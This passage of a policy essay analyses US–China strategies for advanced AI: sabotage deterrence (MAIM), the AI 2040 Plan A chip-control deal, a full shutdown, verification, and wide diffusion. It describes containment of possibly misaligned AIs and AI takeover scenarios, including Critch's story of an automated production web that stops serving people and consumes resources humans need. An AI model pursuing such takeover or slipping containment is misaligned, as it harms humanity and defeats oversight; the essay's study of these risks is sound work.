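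Arnold distinguishes two errors a government can make. It may miss a rival's real attempt to build superintelligence, or it may see an attempt where none exists, for example when the rival is buying chips for a national cloud service. Better surveillance reduces the number of missed attempts but can still leave many false alarms.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any month that a rival is running a secret bid. Surveillance has a 34 percent chance of detecting the bid in each month it is running, and a 2 percent chance of raising a false alarm in each month without one. Over 1,000 months, it would produce about 17 true alarms and 19 false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be attacking an innocent project more than half the time.

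A second, independent alarm would raise the probability that a bid is real from 47 to about 94 percent. But with a 34 percent chance of detection each month, a government would wait about three months on average for that alarm, and a three-month bid would be over by then. Each government also knows that the other faces the same choice between attacking and waiting, and might attack early because it expects to be attacked.

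Spying can itself cause trouble, because an agent who copies a company's research to judge how dangerous it is can also help a competitor catch up. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM describes stealing a model's weights as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The theft might preserve a balance of power, but if the model were misaligned, two countries would have it instead of one.

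Inspections would solve part of the problem, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to allow them. The MIRI essay calls this circular. A country can't credibly threaten to attack secret projects it can't detect, but it needs that threat to get the inspections that would reveal them. It could instead threaten targets it can already see, such as other industries, but that would be closer to blackmail. The argument isn't entirely circular, because ordinary espionage reveals some information, which may be enough for a first, modest bargain.

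### Does sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Developers save their work as they train a model, so they can usually return to an earlier version after an attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably destroyed only about 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI's essay. Abecassis describes war games in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects. Sabotage slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen a game in which it halted development.

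Physical attacks would do more damage but be harder to carry out and much more dangerous. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. That argument assumes an attacker would have to destroy most of the industry. A few strikes might be enough if only a handful of sites could run the most advanced project, or if the attacker wanted only a few months' delay.

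*Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence over racing, because mutual threats slow both sides while a race speeds them up. But it warns that better defences could eventually make covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless, leaving states with no option milder than missile strikes.

Fear of sabotage might also encourage a country to hurry. If it reached superintelligence before anyone attacked, it could use that technology to defend itself, which might end the threat. This incentive is strongest when a project is nearly finished, which is also when its rivals are most likely to attack.

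### Should AI projects be easy to attack?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM, their proposal, for many of these dangers when they come from the race itself, such as poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs. Governments will spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, so it would be safer to agree on limits and ways to communicate. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a war if it lost all hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models.

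This answers the complaint that MAIM would introduce sabotage into a peaceful world, but not the more specific disagreement about whether datacentres should stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting them in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because a project nobody can stop gives everyone else a reason to panic.

Mazarr instead recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. Under this proposal, the two governments would promise not to attack each other's projects, monitor those projects closely, and try to stay near each other in capability. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. They aim to avoid disaster however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it.

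The choice depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence could arrive. Mazarr expects progress in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with long delays before discoveries become weapons. If he is right, no single month of research would be worth a war, and strong defences would calm both sides. But if a few months could bring a decisive lead, the same defences would protect a project seeking dominance. Because sabotage would fail against a hardened project, a rival that feared it might conclude that only a much larger attack could work.

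Nobody knows which of these worlds is more likely, and the governments might disagree. An American government that expected gradual progress could disperse its datacentres to protect them. A Chinese government that expected a sudden jump might then see the move as preparation for one. Sabotage is just as easy to misread, because the victim could reasonably suspect an attempt to get ahead even if the attacker wants to preserve a balance. In Plan B of *AI 2040*, the United States does use sabotage to try to get ahead.

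*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers another way to reduce the fear, which is for the leading country to show that it would not use overwhelming power against others. Its rivals might only need to trust it enough to prefer waiting over going to war.

### MIRI's verdict on "Threat of Sabotage"

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario as high, and they are very uncertain about whether the scenario would arise or how stable it would be. Its stability depends mainly on how well rivals can see each other's projects, their ability to sabotage them, and "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Rivals must be able to detect and stop a project within that time.

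For threats of sabotage to keep rivals level, companies would have to protect their models well enough to keep them from terrorists, but not so well that foreign governments couldn't observe or sabotage them. Repeated attacks could also use up the available methods, because victims would repair each weakness after it was exploited.

Governments could improve all three factors. Barnett and Scher mention the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly over one another's territory to check on military activity, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries scrapped warships. AI powers might similarly allow monitoring and dismantle some datacentres. But if they already had AIs that could automate research, breakout times could be very short even with little computing power. They might have to delete those systems, and it would be hard to prove that no copies remained.

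Barnett and Scher's examples of past sabotage include Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that governments will sabotage a dangerous weapons programme, but none of the targets had a nuclear arsenal like China's or America's, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

Even successful deterrence might not prevent an AI takeover. Two countries could stop fearing domination by each other and still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons. Sabotage would reduce that danger only if they also feared misaligned AI, including their own.

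### What governments have done since

The public signs from 2026 point more towards competition than mutual restraint. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) quotes a January strategy memo, signed by the Secretary of Defense, on the need to "maintain overmatch" in the AI arms race. Overmatch means clear military superiority, which is hard to reconcile with rivals staying level. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

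China is also alarmed about what American AI could do. Its state security minister wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026). But that statement falls well short of a threat to attack the projects that build American AI. Mazarr thinks neither government has so far behaved as if it expected a sudden strategic defeat.

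Attacking datacentres has nevertheless moved closer to ordinary policy debate. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes a report urging the United States to prepare responses to China's AI development, including possible strikes on Chinese datacentres. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) identifies the report's author as Jacob Stokes. The report is an outside expert's recommendation, not government policy. Strikes that stopped only China would also preserve an American lead, whereas MAIM would require the United States to hold back as well.

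States could prepare for sabotage in secret without any of this. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little reason to spy on a rival's technology or plan attacks on it. But an unannounced capability does little to deter a rival, because the rival doesn't know what would provoke its use.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. A visible intelligence explosion could make them willing to take that risk. In 1962, the United States accepted a serious risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

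### From a pause to a treaty

MAIM is best understood as a temporary measure. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would hold off destabilising projects for some years, until governments could move to a system with better verification. To work permanently, it would have to stop every serious bid. If rivals catch 72 percent of twelve-month bids, their chance of catching three in a row is 37 percent. For three-month bids, the chance of catching three in a row is 2 percent. The threat would therefore have to discourage nearly all attempts, while AI progress shortened the time available to detect them.

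A treaty wouldn't necessarily remove the threat of force. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows "Protective Actions", including narrowly targeted airstrikes, as a last resort against a state that tries to build superintelligence. The draft's commentary calls the deterrence this provides "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". But the parties would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden and when they could use force, and inspectors could supply better evidence than spies.

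An early act of sabotage could frighten both governments into negotiating. It could just as easily lead them to move their projects into bunkers and stop talking, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. The war games that Abecassis describes suggest that both sides might instead keep racing, but more slowly.

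## What would a partly coordinated world look like?

Threats of sabotage could at best buy time for an agreement. The most detailed proposal for an agreement is Plan A, the main scenario of *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China slow AI down together while keeping their own companies, governments and armed forces. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but does intend it to predict what would happen if governments adopted the plan. Scott Alexander (2026), who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that it has the United States make only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it realistically would, which includes trying to thwart the United States.

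In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the plan's own authors individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Their analysis also gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply about a 2 to 8 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and that it lasts a decade without collapsing or becoming seriously impaired.

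### From counting chips to handing over power

The deal comes in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. As *A short summary of AI 2040* explains, each country declares its computing hardware, and all training of new models stops while negotiators settle the rules. The two governments then take joint control of the supply of new chips. Few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them, so the governments can order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and can send inspectors to check that they comply.

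Existing chips take more work to find. Most are in datacentres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and the governments can trace many of the others through sales records. They move the chips to licensed sites, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

Frontier companies must also publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, a policy called "total research transparency". The companies keep the weights private, because a secret project could use published weights to speed up its own research, and terrorists could strip out the safeguards. Because the algorithms are public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

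From the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same time and rate. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Companies run millions or even billions of these systems, many of which work on alignment. Nobody can be sure that the AIs share human goals, so safety depends mainly on containment. The datacentres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. In this scenario, such precautions aren't expected to contain a superintelligence, so the two countries don't build one yet.

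In Alexander's scenario, economies meanwhile grow by tens or even hundreds of percent a year, and an American "citizen's dividend" rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Governments confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor, partly so that no country can outgrow the rest and restart the arms race.

Around 2040, when researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". An AI then controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup, while human leaders still decide everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. The world is on an intermediate trajectory for the eleven years before that final state, which is itself still multipolar only if a country could take back enough power to resist the others.

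### What holds the deal together

The two countries don't trust each other, so the plan has to ensure that neither gains by cheating. Alexander reports the project's estimate that the countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret AI program using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage, and by then the deal should have served its purpose.

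The size of a secret Chinese project depends on whether the 1.5 percent refers to China's chips or the world's. Alexander applies it to each country's own chips. If China still has about 15 percent of the world's AI computing performance, as Segal reported for May 2025, its hidden chips would be only about 0.2 percent of the world total. But if inspectors lost track of 1.5 percent of the world's chips and China had all the missing ones, the secret project would have a tenth as much hardware as the whole country has now.

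Smuggling shows how hard chips are to track. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research nonprofit C4ADS, finds that restricted chips still reach China through routes including university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

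If a third of a country's chips are smuggled, inspectors who find every legal chip must still find more than 95 percent of the smuggled ones to account for 98.5 percent of the total. Indictments and investigative reporting cover fewer than half of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate.

Inspectors in 2029 would have an easier job in some ways. China's government would at least have promised to help, and chips smuggled by 2025 would matter much less. If China's stock doubles every seven months, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world, it will grow about 35-fold between the end of 2025 and the start of 2029. The smuggled third of the 2025 stock would then be about 1 percent of the total. The inspectors' estimate of China's stock would therefore depend mostly on how well governments track chips sold in the last year or two before the deal.

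In a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a Plan A co-author estimates that a covert project has about a 10 percent chance of building AI better than top human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing. Even with good preparation, the project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal.

How long this shortage would hold the project back depends on algorithms. If better methods let the same chips do *g* times as much each year, a hidden project with a thirtieth of the compute reaches the leading companies' old position after

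ln 30 ÷ ln *g* years

This is 3.1 years if methods improve threefold a year, 4.9 years if twofold, and 10.1 years if they improve by 40 percent. Those companies were only about a year from superintelligence when the deal began. On this rough calculation, a delay of more than a decade is plausible only if the deal sharply slows improvement in any methods a secret project could use.

Honest members also benefit from the deal. China is behind, so it gains from a guaranteed tie and from access to American algorithms. Other countries get datacentres, use of the AIs and a share of the new wealth in return for following the rules. The United States gives up a lead that, in the authors' view, it was unlikely to use safely.

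If the deal fails anyway, each side can force the other to destroy its compute, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new datacentres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The reverse would happen in Mongolia, so neither side could use the chips built up under the deal to race ahead.

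### Could a better algorithm break the deal?

Controlling chips is much less useful if dangerous AI no longer needs many of them. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan argued that researchers would probably find a learning method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Publishing all research would spread such a method immediately. The reader wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for disclosing advances.

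One author was open to stricter rules but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy could also undermine the deal, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could run it without the other finding out.

Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic research by making it less profitable, since competitors would get every discovery free. Most progress would then come from adding chips, which inspectors can count. But companies would still gain something from being first, and researchers enjoy publishing, so there would still be reasons to do the research. According to a commenter who had interviewed him, co-author Romeo Dean accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

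Another commenter doubted that regulators could manage it. In their example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its model subtly smarter. The American regulator's 200 staff are also handling complaints about biased models and an ocean datacentre that is harming fish. By the time they act, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. The commenter thought regulation could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. If methods had been improving threefold a year, that slowdown would reduce the rate to about 1.7-fold, and the hidden project would catch up with the old leaders in about six years.

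Plan A considers a sudden breakthrough unlikely because researchers have long tried and failed to copy the brain's efficiency. But only humans were doing that research, and by the mid-2030s the scenario has millions of AIs as capable as the best human experts. The rules require publicly released models to be bad at AI research, but a government might secretly find a way around that restriction.

### Signing in order to cheat

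The authors argue that no government would find a covert project worth attempting, because it would have less than a 10 percent chance of victory. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could gain even if its secret project failed, because signing the deal would slow America down.

Suppose China values a secret victory at 100, a tie under the deal at 50 and an open race at 20. Its covert project has a 10 percent chance of winning, and there is a chance *q* that inspectors discover it and the race resumes. Signing and cheating is then worth

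10 + 20*q* + 50 × (0.9 − *q*) = 55 − 30*q*

Signing in bad faith is always worth more than 20, so it can be better than racing. It is also better than honest membership, which is worth 50, if the chance of discovery is below one in six. A low chance of victory therefore isn't enough to deter cheating. Inspectors also have to catch cheats fairly often, or the punishment has to be worse than a return to the race.

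The United States would prefer an honest China to a cheating one, but a secret Chinese project with a small fraction of the leaders' old compute may be less dangerous than an open race in which China uses everything it has. *A short summary of AI 2040* defends Plan A in a similar way, noting that the frontier companies already contain something like a set of secret projects. Another reader described Plan A, fairly it seems, as a trade in which America gives up some of its lead for several years of alignment research, knowing that China will cheat in small ways and eventually leave the agreement. The trade would be a bad one if the research made little progress, because American companies would have shared their algorithms and gained little safety in return.

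### Countries that refuse to join

Alexander thinks it desirable but not strictly necessary for other countries to participate, since none of them could do much with AI alone. Friedman disagrees, because the chip industry depends on places like Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which would want something in return for their help.

A nuclear-armed country that refused to join would be harder to deal with. Other powers might risk an airstrike on a secret datacentre in a weak state, but probably not on one in Russia. Such a country could still use published research, and it wouldn't need to hide its project, so estimates that rely on inspectors finding the project wouldn't apply.

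A holdout's main difficulty would be getting chips. The licensed factories wouldn't sell to it, and one commenter believed that most AI chips break after about five years. One author argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have so much more computing power. The same would be true of an open holdout, unless it found a much more efficient algorithm. Plan A could therefore probably survive the refusal of a country with nuclear weapons but no chip industry. It could not survive China's refusal, and Taiwan's would be nearly as damaging.

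### Who settles disputes?

The plan has detailed rules for inspecting computers but few for resolving disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post from 2026, asks whether the plan is meant to include "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The post discusses a scene set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that can learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The president phones Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries.

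One author replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author added that even improvising case by case, with open research and vulnerable datacentres, would improve on the present. This may be true, but governments will want to know how a dispute could end before they make much of their economies vulnerable to a rival.

Destroying compute might also hurt one side more than the other. Suppose the American and Chinese economies were the same size, and losing the datacentres would reduce American output by 60 percent and Chinese output by 30 percent. Both countries would be much poorer, but China's economy would be 75 percent larger than America's. A government that cared mostly about relative power might find this attractive. Friedman also worries that a false alarm could lead a government to seize or destroy datacentres before the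 other side acted.

The inspections also threaten ordinary people's privacy. Governments could read most of what people ask AI systems, because Plan A guarantees privacy for only a tiny share of computing power. The author who replied thought surveillance would be even worse under the alternatives other than a complete halt, because fewer companies would control AI and the public would know less about it. The author also thought the plan could work with much more private use.

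### How long do such agreements last?

Arms control gives some evidence. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, entered into force in 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (Messmer, 2026) notes that the two countries then had no agreed limits on these weapons for the first time in more than 50 years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), President Trump had declined to take up a proposal from President Putin.

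The treaty's end also removed the monitoring and transparency that, according to RUSI's *Beyond New START*, had helped the two countries avoid misunderstandings. They could still keep to the old limits informally, but the Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* calls this an "unstable equilibrium" that events inside or outside either country could upset. An AI deal that lost its inspectors would be in a similar position, with the added risk that a few months of cheating might be decisive.

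The nuclear deal with Iran took effect in January 2016, and the United States left it in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. The deal failed because a new American president thought it was a bad one, and better monitoring would not have changed that. Plan A would have to survive at least two presidential elections between 2029 and 2040.

Other agreements have done better. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future formats of nuclear arms control* considers legally binding treaties the most stable kind of arms control because they are comparatively hard to leave.

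These three agreements lasted about 12, 2 and 30 years before a party suspended or left them. Three failures in 44 years of operation is a rate of about 7 percent a year. The paper's 48 percent chance of failure over ten years is close to this, at 6.3 percent a year. At 6.3 percent, Plan A would have a 49 percent chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040.

But all three examples are agreements that ended, which makes the record look worse than it is. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Including it lowers the rate to about 3 percent a year and raises the chance of lasting eleven years to 72 percent. However, that treaty lets the great powers keep their nuclear weapons, while Plan A would require them to give up a technology that might let one of them dominate, so the higher rate seems the better guide.

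### Stopping altogether

Plan S, for "shutdown", would stop frontier AI development completely. The authors take it seriously, and one of them wrote that it might even be better than Plan A. Their main objection, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*, is that even a well-implemented Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another dangerous race. A longer pause also gives secret projects more time. They think the best versions would stop development, then spend several years planning how to resume it.

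MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, which allows airstrikes as a last resort, proposes a similar halt (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research. People could keep using current AI that is safe, and the halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also sets out possible treaty language to prevent superintelligence. Its authors say they are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustration.

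Under Plan A, companies publish their research so that everyone can see what is dangerous, while under the MIRI draft, governments forbid some research so that dangerous methods develop more slowly. The ban would leave a hidden project with less published research to copy, but a few people working on an idea are much harder to detect than a large datacentre.

A commenter on Plan A suggested making a halt last longer by destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the agreement collapsed, the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again. One Plan A author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that 100,000 hidden chips would matter more in a world with few computers.

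The choice between Plan A and Plan S depends heavily on how stable an agreement would be. Suppose Plan A needs eleven years and has an 80 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover if it lasts that long. If it collapses early, the chance is still 35 percent because of its safety research. Suppose Plan S needs 25 years and has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a takeover if it lasts, but only 25 percent if it collapses. The 25 percent is Lifland's estimate for an open race, and the other figures are only illustrative.

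| Yearly risk of collapse | Plan A avoids takeover | Plan S avoids takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 57% | 38% |
| 3% | 67% | 55% |
| 1% | 75% | 76% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 82% |

With these numbers, Plan S is better only if the yearly risk of collapse is about 1 percent or less. But destroying the chip industry would make a collapse less dangerous. If doing so raised the chance of avoiding takeover after a collapse from 25 to 50 percent, Plan S would reach 58 percent in the first row, slightly ahead of Plan A. Governments that expect their agreement to fail should therefore care a lot about how quickly anyone could start racing again.

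The table also assumes expert-level AIs help to solve alignment. A critic responding to Mowshowitz's article thought people would inevitably lose control of millions of such systems, however closely they watched them. If the critic is right, Plan A should pause at a lower level of capability, which would make it much more like Plan S.

### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have agreed to very little. Tsinghua CISS, the security research centre of Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists the main steps. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both governments said they would continue to cooperate on AI.

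The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to open a direct channel on AI after another summit in May 2026, according to MEXC's *U.S. and China agreed to start a government-level AI dialogue* (2026). Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution have also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019. These contacts could help in a crisis or prepare the way for a treaty, but none obliges either country to declare its chips, admit inspectors or limit training.

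Tsinghua CISS sees verification and a lack of trust as serious obstacles to military cooperation on AI, and recommends building on principles the two countries have already accepted. Friedman also prefers to start with narrow obligations, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections and common tests for specific catastrophic capabilities. These steps would be much easier to agree on than Plan A, but most of the race would continue.

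Many politicians in Washington are more concerned with staying ahead of China. In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese AI models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that the United States had to pay to remove from its telephone networks. It attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models and recommended penalizing those responsible. Under Plan A, by contrast, American companies would voluntarily give China their algorithms.

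Congress is also considering how to regulate AI companies at home. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to Plan A because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits would work as a shared ceiling only if China had similar ones and each country could check the other's compliance.

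The technology for verifying agreements isn't ready either. Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or isn't on track. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes a possible design that still needs to be critiqued on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more optimistic about some kinds of agreement, though he expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. He argues that research now could make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a threat to national secrets. Either government could begin that research without waiting for a treaty.

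## What happens if advanced AI spreads to many actors?

A deal like Plan A works only while a few governments can control the supply of chips. If they can't, or don't want to, advanced AI may spread to dozens of states, hundreds of companies, and universities, charities and criminal gangs. Just over half of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey expected something like this by 2035. Models that anyone can download are already only months behind the best closed ones.

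Suppose advanced AI spreads to many actors and things start well. No actor is strong enough to disarm all the others, and none tries. AIs help to run hospitals, power grids and armies, and a breakthrough in one country reaches the others within a year. If this lasted and people stayed in charge, it would be a multipolar outcome with unusually many powers. But a small group could misuse the technology, or people could gradually lose control while still at peace.

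### The case for spreading it widely

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on secure AI and neurotechnology, argues for decentralisation in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. She thinks people consider a single, centrally controlled project safe partly because they have given its dangers less thought. She argues that such a project could impose one set of values on everyone, that the struggle to lead it would favour ruthless people, and that it would give attackers a single, extremely valuable target.

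Her alternative relies partly on many people checking for errors. Companies test their models before release, but the public often finds flaws that the testers missed. If 100 testers each have a 1 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 63 percent. A million users with a chance of only one in 100,000 each are almost certain to find it. But if one in every hundred people who find flaws would exploit them, then in a model with 1,000 flaws, attackers would be the first to find about ten. Public testing is therefore safest when developers can fix a flaw for everyone at once, which they can't do with a model that people have already downloaded.

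Duettmann also hopes for a healthier kind of competition. In one proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, many specialised systems that each perform a limited task can together do everything a single general AI could. Personal AIs might find trading partners for their users, negotiate terms and check that the other side would honour them. Two AIs able to read each other's code might cooperate where two strangers would not. This would help rivals avoid actions that they would all regret.

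Her model for stronger defences is seL4, a small operating-system core that gives each part of a computer access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one part doesn't automatically get the rest. Engineers have proved this isolation mathematically, and autonomous systems using seL4 withstood a challenge organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

The Foresight Institute has developed similar ideas into a scenario called the d/acc pathway, for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing people such as Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In this scenario, many groups build protective technology and better ways to coordinate. In a companion scenario, "Tool AI", people seek most of the benefits of advanced AI from powerful systems with little ability to act on their own. The institute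 has also published forecasting questions about milestones in both, so later events can provide evidence against either scenario.

These futures depend on demanding assumptions. Defence has to improve at least as fast as attack, and specialised tools have to compete with general agents that many customers may find more convenient. Small actors need enough computing power and enough time to catch up. Some of the protective technology isn't ready. Duettmann acknowledges that computing on encrypted data doesn't yet work for large AI systems, and that privacy tools are usually harder to use and more expensive than ordinary ones. She claims only that decentralised futures are underexplored, which is easier to defend than claiming they would be safer.

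### When small groups can do great harm

Misuse is the strongest objection to diffusion, because the safety of a world with thousands of AI powers could depend on the restraint of its worst member. Suppose 10,000 groups could carry out a catastrophic attack, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of attempting one in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is about 10 percent a year. Defences that stop 99 percent of attacks would reduce the annual risk of catastrophe to about 0.1 percent, but if the number of capable groups grew a hundredfold, the risk would return to about 10 percent. Threats of retaliation would do little to stop a group that expected to die or remain anonymous.

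Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe if organisations continued as they were. Even with practical safety measures, they put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks above 10 percent. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, both far short of extinction. The figures cover every way AI might develop, so they don't measure how much the spread of advanced AI to many actors adds to the danger.

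Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, considers software and biology separately in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Companies neglect security because new features earn more money than repairs, but cheap AI programmers would let them do both. A small hospital that can't afford a security team could have AI agents watch its network day and night and install updates, which would shorten the delay that the Firefox attacks exploited.

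Barak is less sure about biological weapons. An attacker needs materials and equipment as well as knowledge, and has to avoid detection throughout. But many people may be able to get the materials, so knowledge is a larger part of the obstacle. Companies can train their models to refuse dangerous questions, though Barak thinks this only delays the danger, because openly available models keep improving. He wants governments to use the delay to detect outbreaks early, make vaccines faster, improve protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. A world where many actors have advanced AI could probably survive many more cyberattacks than engineered pandemics, so its prospects depend heavily on whether these defenses are ready in time.

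### Restricting access or widening it

Measures against misuse conflict with measures against concentrated power. To keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, a government might restrict the best models to trusted organisations, keep research secret and limit open models. This could leave courts, journalists and opposition parties with much weaker AI than the officials they are supposed to watch. Making everything public would help both these watchdogs and the terrorists. Barak thinks neither extreme would end well and prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. He worries more than many safety researchers about giving advanced AI only to a selected few.

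Monitoring can ease the conflict. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering whether to use an American model for a secret plan. The officer may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but has much more to lose if the request might expose the plan. To protect ordinary users' privacy, AI monitors could read requests under strict rules about what they may report, with no human access to the data.

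Monitoring only works when a company runs the model, since nobody can monitor a downloaded copy on an attacker's own computers. A new danger would appear first in closed models, so defenders would have until open models caught up to prepare. The current lag is long enough to fix many software flaws but probably too short to build a system for producing vaccines quickly.

Distributing AI widely doesn't guarantee a balance of power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that if several people have access to an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity, any of them could try to use it against the rest. Wide distribution protects against this only if the others' AIs are strong and ready enough to stop the attempt.

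### A web of companies that stops serving people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 online post by the researcher Andrew Critch, describes how humans could die out even if the defences hold and nobody misuses AI.

His story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Software companies use it to build assistants for managers, who soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't use the software fall behind. It spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.

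The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Suppliers of materials, builders, property companies and utilities join robotic manufacturers in a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One member adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

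Goods are now plentiful and very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the records they need to understand what the companies are doing. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. The courts can't help because they judge competition cases by consumer welfare, which has improved. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or ruin resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

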